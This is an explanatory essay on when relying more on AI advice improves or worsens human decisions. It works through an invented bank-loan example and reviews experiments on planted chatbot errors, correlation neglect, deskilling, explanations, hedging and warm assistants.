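The bank now makes 50 more mistakes per 1,000 files, even though its officers defer much more often to an AI that is the better judge on average. The officers also do slightly worse than the AI would by itself. The extra deference did harm because officers were already good at choosing when to defer. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) models this skill by assuming that people can use private information to follow a recommendation more often where they would otherwise have made a mistake.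 Before the campaign, officers who disagreed with the AI were three and a half times as likely to follow its advice when it was right as when it was wrong. After the campaign, they were equally likely to follow it in either case.

The campaign would have helped if it had raised both rates by 20 points, to 90% and 40%. Accuracy would then have been 80 + 0.9 × 17 − 0.4 × 12 = 90.5%. In general, accuracy falls if the rise in *f*<sub>W</sub> multiplied by (*h* − *c*) is larger than the rise in *f*<sub>R</sub> multiplied by (*a* − *c*).

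Under the formula, accuracy can fall as reliance grows for any of four reasons: the AI is worse than the person, people lose the ability to tell good advice from bad, their own skill or effort drops, or they start using the AI for tasks it does less well.

### An AI that is worse than the person

If a person follows the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong, at a rate *f*, their accuracy is *h* + *f*(*a* − *h*), where *h* is their accuracy without the AI and *a* is the AI's accuracy. More reliance then moves the person's accuracy closer to the AI's, so if the AI is less accurate than the person, they make more mistakes as they rely on it more.

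In one of the ten datasets that *Beyond AI advice* reanalyses, people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative. They were right 88% of the time alone, and the AI was right 84% of the time. Following all its advice would have lowered their accuracy by four percentage points.

Advice from a weaker system can still help someone who chooses well when to take it. Suppose the bank's AI is right in only 70% of files and its mistakes are independent of the officers'. At their original rates, officers switch to the AI's answer in 70% of the files where only the AI is right and 20% of those where only they are right. Their accuracy is then 80 + 0.7 × 14 − 0.2 × 24 = 85%, five points higher than without the AI. After seeing this gain in a pilot with careful officers, the bank could launch a campaign to increase reliance. If the campaign raised both rates to 90%, accuracy would fall to 71%,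 nine points lower than without the AI.

### Lost discrimination

The original campaign, with the 85% accurate AI, did two kinds of damage, which signal detection theory can separate. The theory describes how people tell a signal from noise, and *Beyond AI advice* applies it to telling right advice from wrong. In this model, each recommendation seems more or less sound to the officer. Right recommendations seem sounder on average, but some wrong ones seem sounder than some right ones. The officer follows any recommendation that seems sound enough to pass a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the officer accept more right advice and more wrong advice, without changing how well the officer can tell them apart.

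The table applies the standard version of this model to the invented officers:

| | *f*<sub>R</sub> | *f*<sub>W</sub> | Reliance level | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 70.0% | 20.0% | 49% | 89.5% |
| Same discrimination, best threshold | 82.6% | 33.4% | 62% | 90.0% |
| Same discrimination, much lower threshold | 98.4% | 78.1% | 90% | 87.4% |
| After the campaign, no discrimination | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90% | 84.5% |

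The officers relied on the AI slightly too little at first, and relying on it slightly more would have gained them half a point. Raising their reliance to 90% would have lost them about two points even if they had judged the advice as well as before. The rest of the drop happened because they lost the ability to tell right advice from wrong.

Pressure to follow recommendations can lower decision quality. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models decision-makers who have a reason to follow a recommendation beyond the information it provides, such as an officer who expects blame if an override goes wrong. They follow advice they would otherwise reject based on their own information, and can decide worse than they would without a score. In the model, hiding middling scores can improve decisions, even though it withholds information, because it relieves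 some of this pressure.

Reassurance can have a similar effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. When these two conclusions agreed, seeing them made people follow right advice more often (80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%) but override wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). The agreement was not evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether its two conclusions agreed or differed.

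Accuracy still rose by 3.8 points, because three-quarters of the advice was right. The same two changes in behaviour would have lowered accuracy if the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time.

### Less skill or effort

An officer who expects the AI to be right has less reason to read the accounts closely. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which people have less incentive to make an effort as the AI improves. People working with a better AI can then get worse results than they would with a weaker one.

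Suppose the bank's officers start to skim files, and their unaided accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. The AI is still right in 85% of files, mistakes are still independent, and officers follow right and wrong advice at the original rates of 70% and 20%. Only the AI is now right in 25.5% of files, and only the officer in 10.5%, so final accuracy is 70 + 0.7 × 25.5 − 0.2 × 10.5, or about 85.8%, down from 89.5%. If the bank replaced the system with one that was right 90% of the time, accuracy would recover only to 87.5%.

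The reliance level rises from 49% to 55% because a larger share of officers' disagreements with the AI are now their own mistakes. Officers are no more willing than before to accept either correct or incorrect advice, so RAIR and RSR don't change. A bank that monitored only these two fractions would miss the decline until the system went down and officers had to decide alone.

Losing skill can lower decision quality just as making less effort can, but lost skill is harder to recover. *Beyond AI advice* cites early evidence from education that people learn less when they use AI as a crutch. It also cites studies in which AI helped people who first attempted the problem themselves.

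Officers could also become less useful without becoming less accurate. If they learned the job from the AI's recommendations, they might make more of the same mistakes as the AI. Suppose they are still right in 80% of files, but the share that both they and the AI get right rises from 68% to 76%. Final accuracy falls to 80 + 0.7 × 9 − 0.2 × 4 = 85.5%, because each now makes fewer mistakes that the other could correct.

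### Use on weaker tasks

A successful campaign may also lead people to use the system for more kinds of work. Suppose the bank's officers have been using the AI for 1,000 salaried applicants a month, with the original accuracy of 89.5%. They also decide 500 applications from new businesses without the AI, and get 75% of those right. In total, they make 1,270 right decisions.

Encouraged by their experience, the officers start consulting the AI about new businesses too. Its training data included few of these, and it is right about them only 60% of the time. The officers know its weak points with salaried applicants but haven't learned to spot its mistakes about new businesses. They still follow it in 80% of disagreements, so their accuracy on these files falls to 75 + 0.8 × (60 − 75) = 63%. The bank now makes 1,210 right decisions, 60 fewer than before, although officers consult the AI on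 50% more files.

Nothing has changed for salaried applicants, so a manager who rechecked the original pilot would still find it successful. The bank would have to measure accuracy separately for each kind of application. In 2021, Liu and colleagues ran one of the experiments that Schoeffer and colleagues later reanalysed, and found that performance differed significantly between cases that resembled the AI's training data and cases that didn't.

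### When more reliance helps

If people's own accuracy and the tasks stay the same, more reliance improves accuracy when the AI is right in more than half of the disagreements in which people newly defer to it. A bank can get a first indication of whether this is likely by checking a sample of its officers' overrides. In the invented example, 65% of the officers' overrides were correct before the trust campaign, which would have been a good reason not to discourage most of them.

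In many experiments, people's overrides are much worse than that. Participants in the used-car study overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions, and were wrong to do so more than twice as often as they were right (20.8% of all decisions against 9.7%). In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who saw one type of explanation made wrong overrides in 10.0% of decisions and correct ones in 4.1%. They were right 61.5% of the time, but would have been right about 67% of the time if they had always followed the AI.

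More reliance would also have improved accuracy in the pooled results of *Beyond AI advice*. In the 21% of cases where only the AI was right, people followed it 34% of the time. In the 13% where only the person was right, people kept their answer 80% of the time. By the formula, the advice improved their accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points (0.34 × 21 − 0.20 × 13). Following the AI in every disagreement would have improved it by 8 points.

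More reliance may not help everywhere. In a study of explanations and fairness that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, people without explanations correctly overrode the AI in 21.4% of decisions and wrongly overrode it in 19.0%, so always following it would have lowered their accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. When explanations highlighted only features relevant to the task, people followed the AI slightly more often (61.0% of the time instead of 59.6%) and were slightly less accurate (56.9% instead of 59.5%).

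Schoeffer and colleagues consider it optimal to follow AI advice at a rate equal to the AI's accuracy, because only at that rate can a person be right every time. This is a poor target for people who are bad at telling when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right 70% of the time, someone who overrides it at random is right 58% of the time when they follow 70% of its advice, and 70% of the time when they follow all of it. In an image classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues, asking people to answer before they saw the advice brought the rate at which they followed it closer to the AI's accuracy, but made their final answers less accurate.

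The rule that an override should be right more than half the time also depends on all mistakes being equally bad. At the invented bank, a bad loan loses far more than a repaid one earns. An officer who refuses loans that the AI recommended therefore needs to be right only 12% of the time to save the bank money, but one who grants loans against the AI's advice needs to be right 88% of the time to make it money.

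An average over all overrides can also hide which ones are worth keeping. An audit might find that half the overrides were correct, but that most for salaried applicants were wrong and most for self-employed applicants were right. The bank would then gain by discouraging overrides only for salaried applicants.

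## Experiments in which trust, reliance and accuracy come apart

The questions an AI gets wrong are often ones people would have got wrong anyway, so it is hard to tell how much damage the bad advice did. Some researchers avoid this problem by inserting errors at random, or by choosing questions they know the AI will get wrong.

### Wrong answers planted at random

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, planted errors in an AI's advice on seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people check their first intuition. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The answer is five cents, but most people think of ten.

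In the first experiment, 121 people solved the problems alone. Another 238 had a chat window with GPT-4o beside each problem and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation.

| | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
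| Opened the chat | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed the AI after opening the chat | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Final answer right | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People with the chatbot also rated their confidence in their answers higher, at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people without it. Those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident than the rest.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with using a calculator, where people hand over one step but keep reasoning about the problem. However, the experiment recorded people's answers, not how closely they scrutinised the AI's advice, so someone who copied the chatbot's answer would look the same in the data as someone who read its explanation carefully and was convinced.

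The 79.8% covers only the problems on which people opened the chat. Across all the problems where wrong advice was available, people followed it about 42% of the time (0.528 × 0.798). Many of them would have made the same mistake unaided, since the planted error was the intuitive answer and people working alone got more than half the problems wrong. Because nobody gave an answer before consulting the AI, the 79.8% measures how often people agreed with it, not how often it changed their minds. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm, and having a wrong adviser available lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

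### The break-even point

These results may seem to show that people would be better off without the chatbot, but whether they would depends on how often it is right. If *p* is the share of problems on which the AI is right, then:

accuracy with AI = 71.0% × *p* + 31.5% × (1 − *p*)

People scored 45.8% alone, 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. At these rates, AI advice raises average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 36% of the time, since (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) ≈ 0.36. The chatbot in this experiment was wrong about half the time, and average accuracy still rose to about 51%, the average of 71.0% and 31.5%.

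Access to the chatbot raised confidence by about 12 points but accuracy by only about five, so people who were already overconfident became more so. The experiment shows misplaced reliance and confidence, but it does not show that chatbots do net harm in ordinary use.

The calculation assumes that the AI's error rate would not affect how often people follow its right advice or how often they follow its wrong advice, which is doubtful. After a month, people might stop using a poor chatbot, or check an excellent one's answers even less. The calculation also treats every mistake as equally bad.

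The participants may have been reasonable to follow the chatbot. The experimenters hid the instructions that made it err and, in this experiment, did not tell participants after each problem whether they had got it right. Anyone who had found chatbots good at short maths problems had some reason to follow this one. Guo and colleagues defend judging people by what they could know at the time. By that standard, some of this "surrender" was a sensible policy that failed because the experimenters had made the chatbot err.

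### Time pressure, payment and feedback

Shaw and Nave's second experiment tested whether time pressure makes people defer more to a chatbot. All 485 participants had the chatbot on every problem but one, and about half had only 30 seconds per problem. The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the problem without AI, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the problems with AI. Participants followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3% of the time) as without it (74.6%).

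Shaw and Nave conclude that an accurate AI can reduce the effect of time pressure on people's accuracy. On problems with right advice, time pressure lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% among people who opened the chat at least twice, and from 51.5% to 34.0% among those who opened it once or never. But people chose how often to open the chat, and the difference disappears when everyone is included. In the pooled data from all three experiments, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points both on problems people solved alone and on problems where right advice was available.

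In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer. They also learned after each problem whether they had got it right.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice after opening the chat | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice after opening the chat | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Accuracy without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
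| Accuracy when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy on all problems with AI | 49.6% | 63.3% |

People in the second column followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just warier. They still accepted wrong advice more than half the time. Because they received the money and the feedback together, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the money. Feedback alone would soon have shown them that the chatbot was unreliable.

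The table also shows that the net benefit depended on payment and feedback. Without them, people did about seven percentage points better with this chatbot, which was wrong half the time, than alone. With them, people did no better with the chatbot (63.3%) than alone (64.2%). The same calculation as before gives a break-even point of 31% in the first column and 53% in the second, though these figures are rough because each participant solved only one problem alone. The second is higher because people who try harder get more right by themselves, so bad advice can turn more of their correct answers into wrong ones.

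### Who deferred most

People who trusted AI more also deferred to it more. Shaw and Nave measured trust with three statements from the scale by Jian and colleagues. In the first experiment, each standard deviation of extra trust multiplied the odds that someone would accept a wrong answer by about 3.5. At that rate, a person who would otherwise accept 80% of wrong answers would accept about 93%. More trusting people also opened the chat more often and got fewer problems right when the AI was wrong.

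People who did better on a two-minute intelligence test accepted fewer wrong answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking opened the chat less often, but there was no reliable evidence that they were better at resisting wrong advice once they had opened it. In the second experiment, only trust predicted whether people followed the AI.

Trust and reliance look more closely connected here than in the study by Spillner and colleagues, which found a correlation of 0.25. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after solving the problems, so relying on the chatbot may have raised their trust in it, and trust may also have raised reliance. A bank that saw the same pattern among its officers could not conclude that a campaign to raise trust would raise reliance by the same amount.

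In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after every answer. They were about as confident when the AI had been wrong as when it had been right, so low confidence was a poor sign of bad advice. More confident answers were more likely to be right overall, but a supervisor who rechecked only the low-confidence answers would have missed many of the planted errors.

### Giving up "I don't know"

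Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments had to answer every problem, but in many jobs a person who isn't sure can ask a colleague or order another test. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied whether AI advice makes people less willing to withhold an answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the football team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

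The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always make up an answer. People in the AI groups could ask for the model's answer in the first four experiments and saw it automatically in the last. Some people in the last three experiments earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer.

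Here is how often people declined to answer:

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without payment, people got 27.5% of the questions right when they had no AI and 9.2% when they had it. If the AI had only led people to answer questions they would otherwise have skipped, the number of right answers would not have fallen. Some people must therefore have given up a right answer, or stopped looking for one, and accepted the AI's wrong answer.

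Experiment 2 also measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Refusals in that experiment fell from 17% to 1%. The press article *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) instead pairs the rise in confidence with a fall in refusals from 44% to 3%, which comes from experiment 1b. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that asking people how confident they were had encouraged them to guess, and dropped the question from the later experiments.

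Payment made people more careful with the AI. In experiment 3, where every question came with a reminder of the payment rule, people asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got 16% right instead of 11%. They also declined to answer more often, though still much less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would increase refusals less when AI was available, but none of the three experiments with payment supported this.

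The payment rule also measures decision quality in a way that accounts for refusals. Because gains and losses were equal and declining a question lost nothing, people should answer only when they are more than 50% sure. In experiment 3, paid participants without AI got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, which works out to a loss of about three cents over six questions. Those with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, a loss of about 36 cents.

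Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was nearly always wrong, the fall in refusals cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This argument relies on hindsight, because participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. People who believe an adviser is usually right should stop saying "I don't know" once it has answered. If the AI had been right nine times out of ten, the same fall in refusals would have been an improvement. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether refusals fall as far when the advice is usually correct.

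The questions were also unusual. All the newer models the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. The paper had not been peer reviewed when IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* reported on it.

What remains is still worrying for anyone who counts on staff to refer difficult cases. If officers at the invented bank stop marking files as uncertain once the system has given an answer, the head of credit will have no files to recheck, even when the system is wrong.

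### Agreement that adds no evidence

An AI can also raise people's confidence by agreeing with them. Its agreement is good evidence that they are right if it reached its answer from different information. If it used the same information, its agreement adds little or nothing, and people who treat it as separate confirmation count the same evidence twice. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

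In an example with invented figures, a loan officer initially thinks the caterer who applied for a van loan is equally likely to meet or fail the bank's criteria. The bad year in the accounts is three times as likely for an applicant who fails the criteria as for one who meets them, so on that evidence alone the officer should be 75% sure that the caterer fails. The AI is also 75% sure, but it has read only the same accounts, so the officer should remain 75% sure. An officer who treats the AI's view as independent multiplies odds of 3 to 1 by another 3 to 1, gets 9 to 1, and feels 90% sure.

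Double-counting can change the decision too. Suppose the officer also looks at the order book, and its contents are four times as likely for an applicant who meets the criteria as for one who doesn't. The odds are now 4 to 3 in the caterer's favour. The AI doesn't have the order book, so it still reports 3 to 1 against. The officer has already considered the accounts, so this report adds no information and should make no difference. If the officer counts the accounts again, the odds become 9 to 4 against the caterer, which reverses the better decision.

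Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give a similar medical example in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. A physician doesn't realise that an AI's recommendation already includes key test results, and so counts them twice. A perfectly rational person can never expect to do worse with more information, since they can always ignore it. Amin and colleagues prove that this isn't guaranteed for people who neglect correlation.

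*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) develops the model further. It treats evidence as a set of separate cues and defines overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. In the model, the person adds up both sets of evidence, giving the AI's evidence a weight called trust. Because this trust is a weight in a decision, it is closer to what the rest of this literature calls reliance than to an attitude.

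Their formulas show how much the benefit of AI advice depends on the overlap between the AI's cues and the person's. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time alone and gives the AI's evidence full weight, ignoring the overlap. If the person already has half of the AI's cues, the two together are more accurate than either alone as long as the AI's own accuracy is below about 86%. If the person already has 90% of them, this holds only when the AI's accuracy is between about 77% and 81%. Below that range, the advice makes the person less accurate than they were alone, and above it, the AI would do better by itself.

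In this model, trusting the AI less than its accuracy warrants can lead to better decisions. If the same person gave the AI's evidence half its weight, then at 90% overlap the advice would start to help once the AI was right about 74% of the time, instead of 77%. The person would still count the shared evidence twice, but the double-counting would have less effect. An organisation that used accurate information to correct its staff's distrust of a weak and redundant system could therefore make their decisions less accurate.

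In Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026), Bennouna, one of the researchers, compares the effect to an echo chamber. An AI that repeats what people already think strengthens their belief without giving them new evidence. This describes the model, and Kong and colleagues did not test whether agreement made anyone more confident. Their data come from ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, stated their confidence, saw an AI's response and answered again.

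Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 answers and found that people mostly relied on AI too little. With AI, people's accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, but they gave its information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. When their first answer differed from GPT-4o's, they adopted its answer about 70% of the time. A simulated rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right adopted GPT-4o's answer about 92% of the time, and would have raised accuracy with that model from 85.1% to 87.7%. With a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, the same rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the participants. Kong and colleagues suggest that this is because people could read and judge the model's reasoning, which the rule could not.

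The data provide little evidence about double-counting because the person's information and the AI's overlapped little. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. It was about 20% in maths and close to zero in moral reasoning. The statistical analysis ruled out the possibility that people ignore overlap completely, but could not measure how well they allow for it. A better test would use tasks where the person and the AI read the same documents, as they do in a loan office.

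The results differ from those of the planted-error experiments partly because the experiments were designed differently. ChatBench participants committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, whereas most people with AI in the film experiments had no idea of the answer or never gave one first. The AI models also differed greatly in accuracy, so the appropriate level of reliance differed too. Following GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements was too little because it was right on 88.4% of the questions, while following a model that is nearly always wrong even half as often would be far too much.

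### When the AI disagrees

Agreement may make people too sure, and one experiment suggests that disagreement makes them less sure. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, describes a study of 440 people by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld, published in *Decision Support Systems*. Each participant had a short conversation with another player, decided how much money to give them, and predicted how much the other player had given in return. They rated their confidence, saw an estimate labelled as coming from an AI, and then made a final prediction. The researchers had set the estimate above or below each person's prediction, and no AI had analysed the conversation.

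Confidence fell after the advice, and more so among people who rejected it. Measures of reliance based on switching would count these people as uninfluenced because they kept their answer, yet the advice may have affected them more than it affected those who switched. They still had a reason for doubt, whereas accepting the advice would have settled the disagreement. In a workplace, an officer with such doubts could ask for a second opinion, which would be useful if the system were right but a waste of time if it were wrong.

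The experiment had no group that answered twice without advice, so it doesn't establish that disagreement caused the fall in confidence. Some of the fall may have come from being asked to reconsider. Lower confidence also doesn't mean worse predictions.

Soleimanof and Neufeld also looked at whether people knew when their own judgement was good. Among participants whose confidence tracked their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. The difference was smaller among participants whose confidence tracked their accuracy poorly. This is a sensible pattern of reliance, but the advice was unrelated to the truth, so following it could improve predictions only by luck.

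The result fits correlation neglect better than it first appears to. A rational person should also become less confident when a competent adviser disagrees, and more confident when one agrees for independent reasons. The danger is that confidence changes by the wrong amount, and neither study measured how much change the advice justified.

### Radiologists and their two mistakes

Most of these participants were members of the public solving puzzles. Professionals know more about their work and have more to lose, but they don't necessarily combine advice correctly with their own judgement.

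Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, compared how radiologists used AI predictions with how an ideal decision-maker would have used them. The radiologists missed much of the possible gain because they gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and did not account for the correlation between the two. In an interview with Peter Krass (2025), Moehring described similar results from a second working paper and said that people consistently use such classification tools less well than they could.

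The two mistakes partly offset each other, because a radiologist who discounts the AI's opinion does less harm by double-counting what the AI saw in the scan. Training radiologists to give the AI more weight would correct the discounting, but it could make the double-counting more harmful where most of the AI's information overlaps with theirs. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless both mistakes can be corrected, it is usually better to assign a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

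### What people can still do without the AI

All of these experiments measure decisions made while advice is available. Regular use of advice may also reduce people's skill at deciding without it.

Shaw and Nave cite work by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) on doctors using AI in endoscopy as evidence that repeatedly deferring to AI can make people perform worse without it. Doctors use endoscopy to look for growths, and missing one can harm the patient. If a clinic's unaided detection rate falls after it introduces AI, its doctors may have lost skill, but the clinic may also have become busier or begun to see different patients. The most convincing comparison would be with similar doctors who kept working without AI over the same period.

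Experiments outside medicine have found similar results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report that people who have had AI help give up sooner and do worse when they work alone. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) let people ask for AI help freely during a logical reasoning task, and found that heavy users developed less skill than comparable people who used it less. Because participants chose how much help to take, some of that difference may reflect who asks for help rather than the effect of the help.

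The kind of help an AI gives seems to matter. According to MIT News, people who relied on AI to check facts became 15% worse at detecting fake news. But the MIT Media Lab, where the researchers did the study, adds that people did better afterwards without the AI if it had asked them focused questions and guided them through how to assess a story.

An organisation can miss a loss of skill if it looks only at how people respond to advice, as with the hypothetical officers who began to skim files. To detect the loss, it needs to have people decide some cases without the AI and compare the results with how they did before.

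## How an AI system's manner and explanations win trust

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people often accepted wrong answers that came with a short explanation in a chatbot's usual fluent tone. Designers can change the tone and what the chatbot explains without making its answers more accurate.

Whether such a change improves decisions depends on which answers it leads people to accept. If it raises acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same amount, people follow more advice but are no better at telling good advice from bad. By the earlier formula for final accuracy, adding the same amount *x* to both rates of following has this effect, where *a* is the AI's accuracy alone and *h* is the person's:

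change in accuracy = *x*(*a* − *h*)

At the invented bank, the AI is right in 85% of files and officers alone are right in 80%. A friendlier screen that made officers accept both right and wrong advice ten percentage points more often would produce five more right decisions per 1,000 files. A feature that made them accept right advice ten points more often and wrong advice ten points less often would produce 29 more.

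### Explanations

Early studies found that people made more accurate decisions with explained AI advice than alone, but this did not show that explanations helped them see when the AI's reasoning was bad, as many researchers had hoped. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) covers eight such studies, and in every one the AI alone would have been more accurate still. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with explained advice, while the AI managed 87%. When an AI is that much more accurate than people, almost anything that makes them follow it more will raise their accuracy, even if they can't tell when it is wrong.

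Bansal and colleagues therefore matched the AI's accuracy to the average person's in the LSAT experiment described earlier and in two other tasks, judging whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive. They recruited 1,626 people online. Everyone who had the AI saw its recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or short written arguments for the LSAT questions. People earned more for right answers and found out after each question whether they had got it right.

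On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer reached 88%. These explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, as they had on the LSAT questions. With *a* and *h* nearly equal, the formula predicts that the two effects will roughly cancel out. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

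On the LSAT, 63% of people who saw one kind of expert-written explanation rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. A company that chose between the two displays based on user ratings would have picked the explanations.

The LSAT explanations may have misled people because one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, in the same tone and at the same length. Someone who can't solve the question has little chance of telling a good argument from a well-written bad one. Language models can produce such arguments for almost any answer. In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, plain-language explanations did not help people resist wrong advice.

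An explanation does help when it makes the answer easy to check. If a program reports that 8,051 is not a prime number because it equals 83 × 97, anyone with a calculator can confirm this in seconds. If the number were prime, any two smaller numbers the program offered would give the wrong product. In experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations likewise reduced over-reliance when they were easy to understand.

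Most decisions at work can't be proved right this neatly, but some explanations come close to a proof. Suppose the bank's system explains its refusal of the caterer with the sentence "recent trading performance indicates elevated risk". That sentence could accompany a right recommendation or a wrong one, so it doesn't help the officer tell which this is. If the screen instead shows the entry in the accounts that the system counted as a trading loss, the officer can open the invoice and see that the caterer had bought an oven, which isn't a trading loss.

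Bansal and colleagues' book-review task offers a little evidence for this. The AI's mistakes were mostly on reviews that people found easy, and explaining its recommendation made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that people who had noticed obvious mistakes relied on the AI less. But this was one task out of three, and it differed from the LSAT task in other ways too.

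Showing arguments on both sides had a more limited effect. When the AI was unsure, people who also saw the case for its second choice agreed with the AI less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve; doubting a recommendation helps only if people can work out whether the doubt is justified.

### Stated confidence

In Bansal and colleagues' study, the model's raw confidence matched its accuracy poorly, so the researchers corrected it using separate data, which made the confidence percentages informative. In each set of 50 reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident.

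A chatbot more often expresses doubt in words, with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". What matters is whether the hedges fall on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. To illustrate, suppose that people follow 90% of plain answers and 60% of hedged ones. These two rates are invented, but the mistakes are distributed as they were in the review tasks:

| Answers with a hedge | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
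|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| All 50 | 60% | 60% |
| A random 25 | 75% | 75% |
| The 25 least confident | 77% | 64% |

Only the hedges in the last row help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot that hedges on everything gives no more information about where its mistakes are than one that never hedges, although it may look more honest.

Hedging seems to lower trust. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes an earlier study of a search engine built on a language model. When its answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, people were less inclined to trust it and agreed with it less. This drop would help people if the hedged answers were less reliable than the others and harm them if they weren't, but a company that tracked only trust would count it as a loss either way.

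An organisation can check whether a chatbot's hedged answers are wrong more often than its other answers by having someone mark 200 answers as right or wrong and comparing the two error rates. If the rates are about the same, staff should ignore the hedges.

### Warmth and personal touches

Yazan and colleagues tested whether a warm or personalised manner makes people trust an AI assistant and follow its advice. They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to imagine a city planning a flood barrier, where experts wanted to set money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which gave everyone the same arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, participants decided and rated their confidence again.

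The assistant came in four versions. The warm version praised participants' questions and used emojis. The personalised version explained its points with analogies from participants' jobs, studies or hobbies. A third version did both, and a plain version did neither.

Neither warmth nor personalisation had a detectable effect on trust. Between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, depending on the version of the assistant, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The plain assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone and personalisation alone each weakened this effect by about seven points, while the version with both lowered confidence about as much as the plain one.

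This result counts against the assumption that a friendlier assistant wins more trust. One possible reason is that people already found the plain assistant fairly warm (4.5 on a seven-point scale), so the experiment compared a warm assistant with a warmer one. Most of the persuasion may also have come from the arguments themselves. Some people might have changed their minds without talking to any assistant, since the experiment had no comparison group that reconsidered without one, though only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it. Because the scenario had no right answer, it is impossible to tell whether the people who switched made better or worse decisions.

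The study also found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow its advice.

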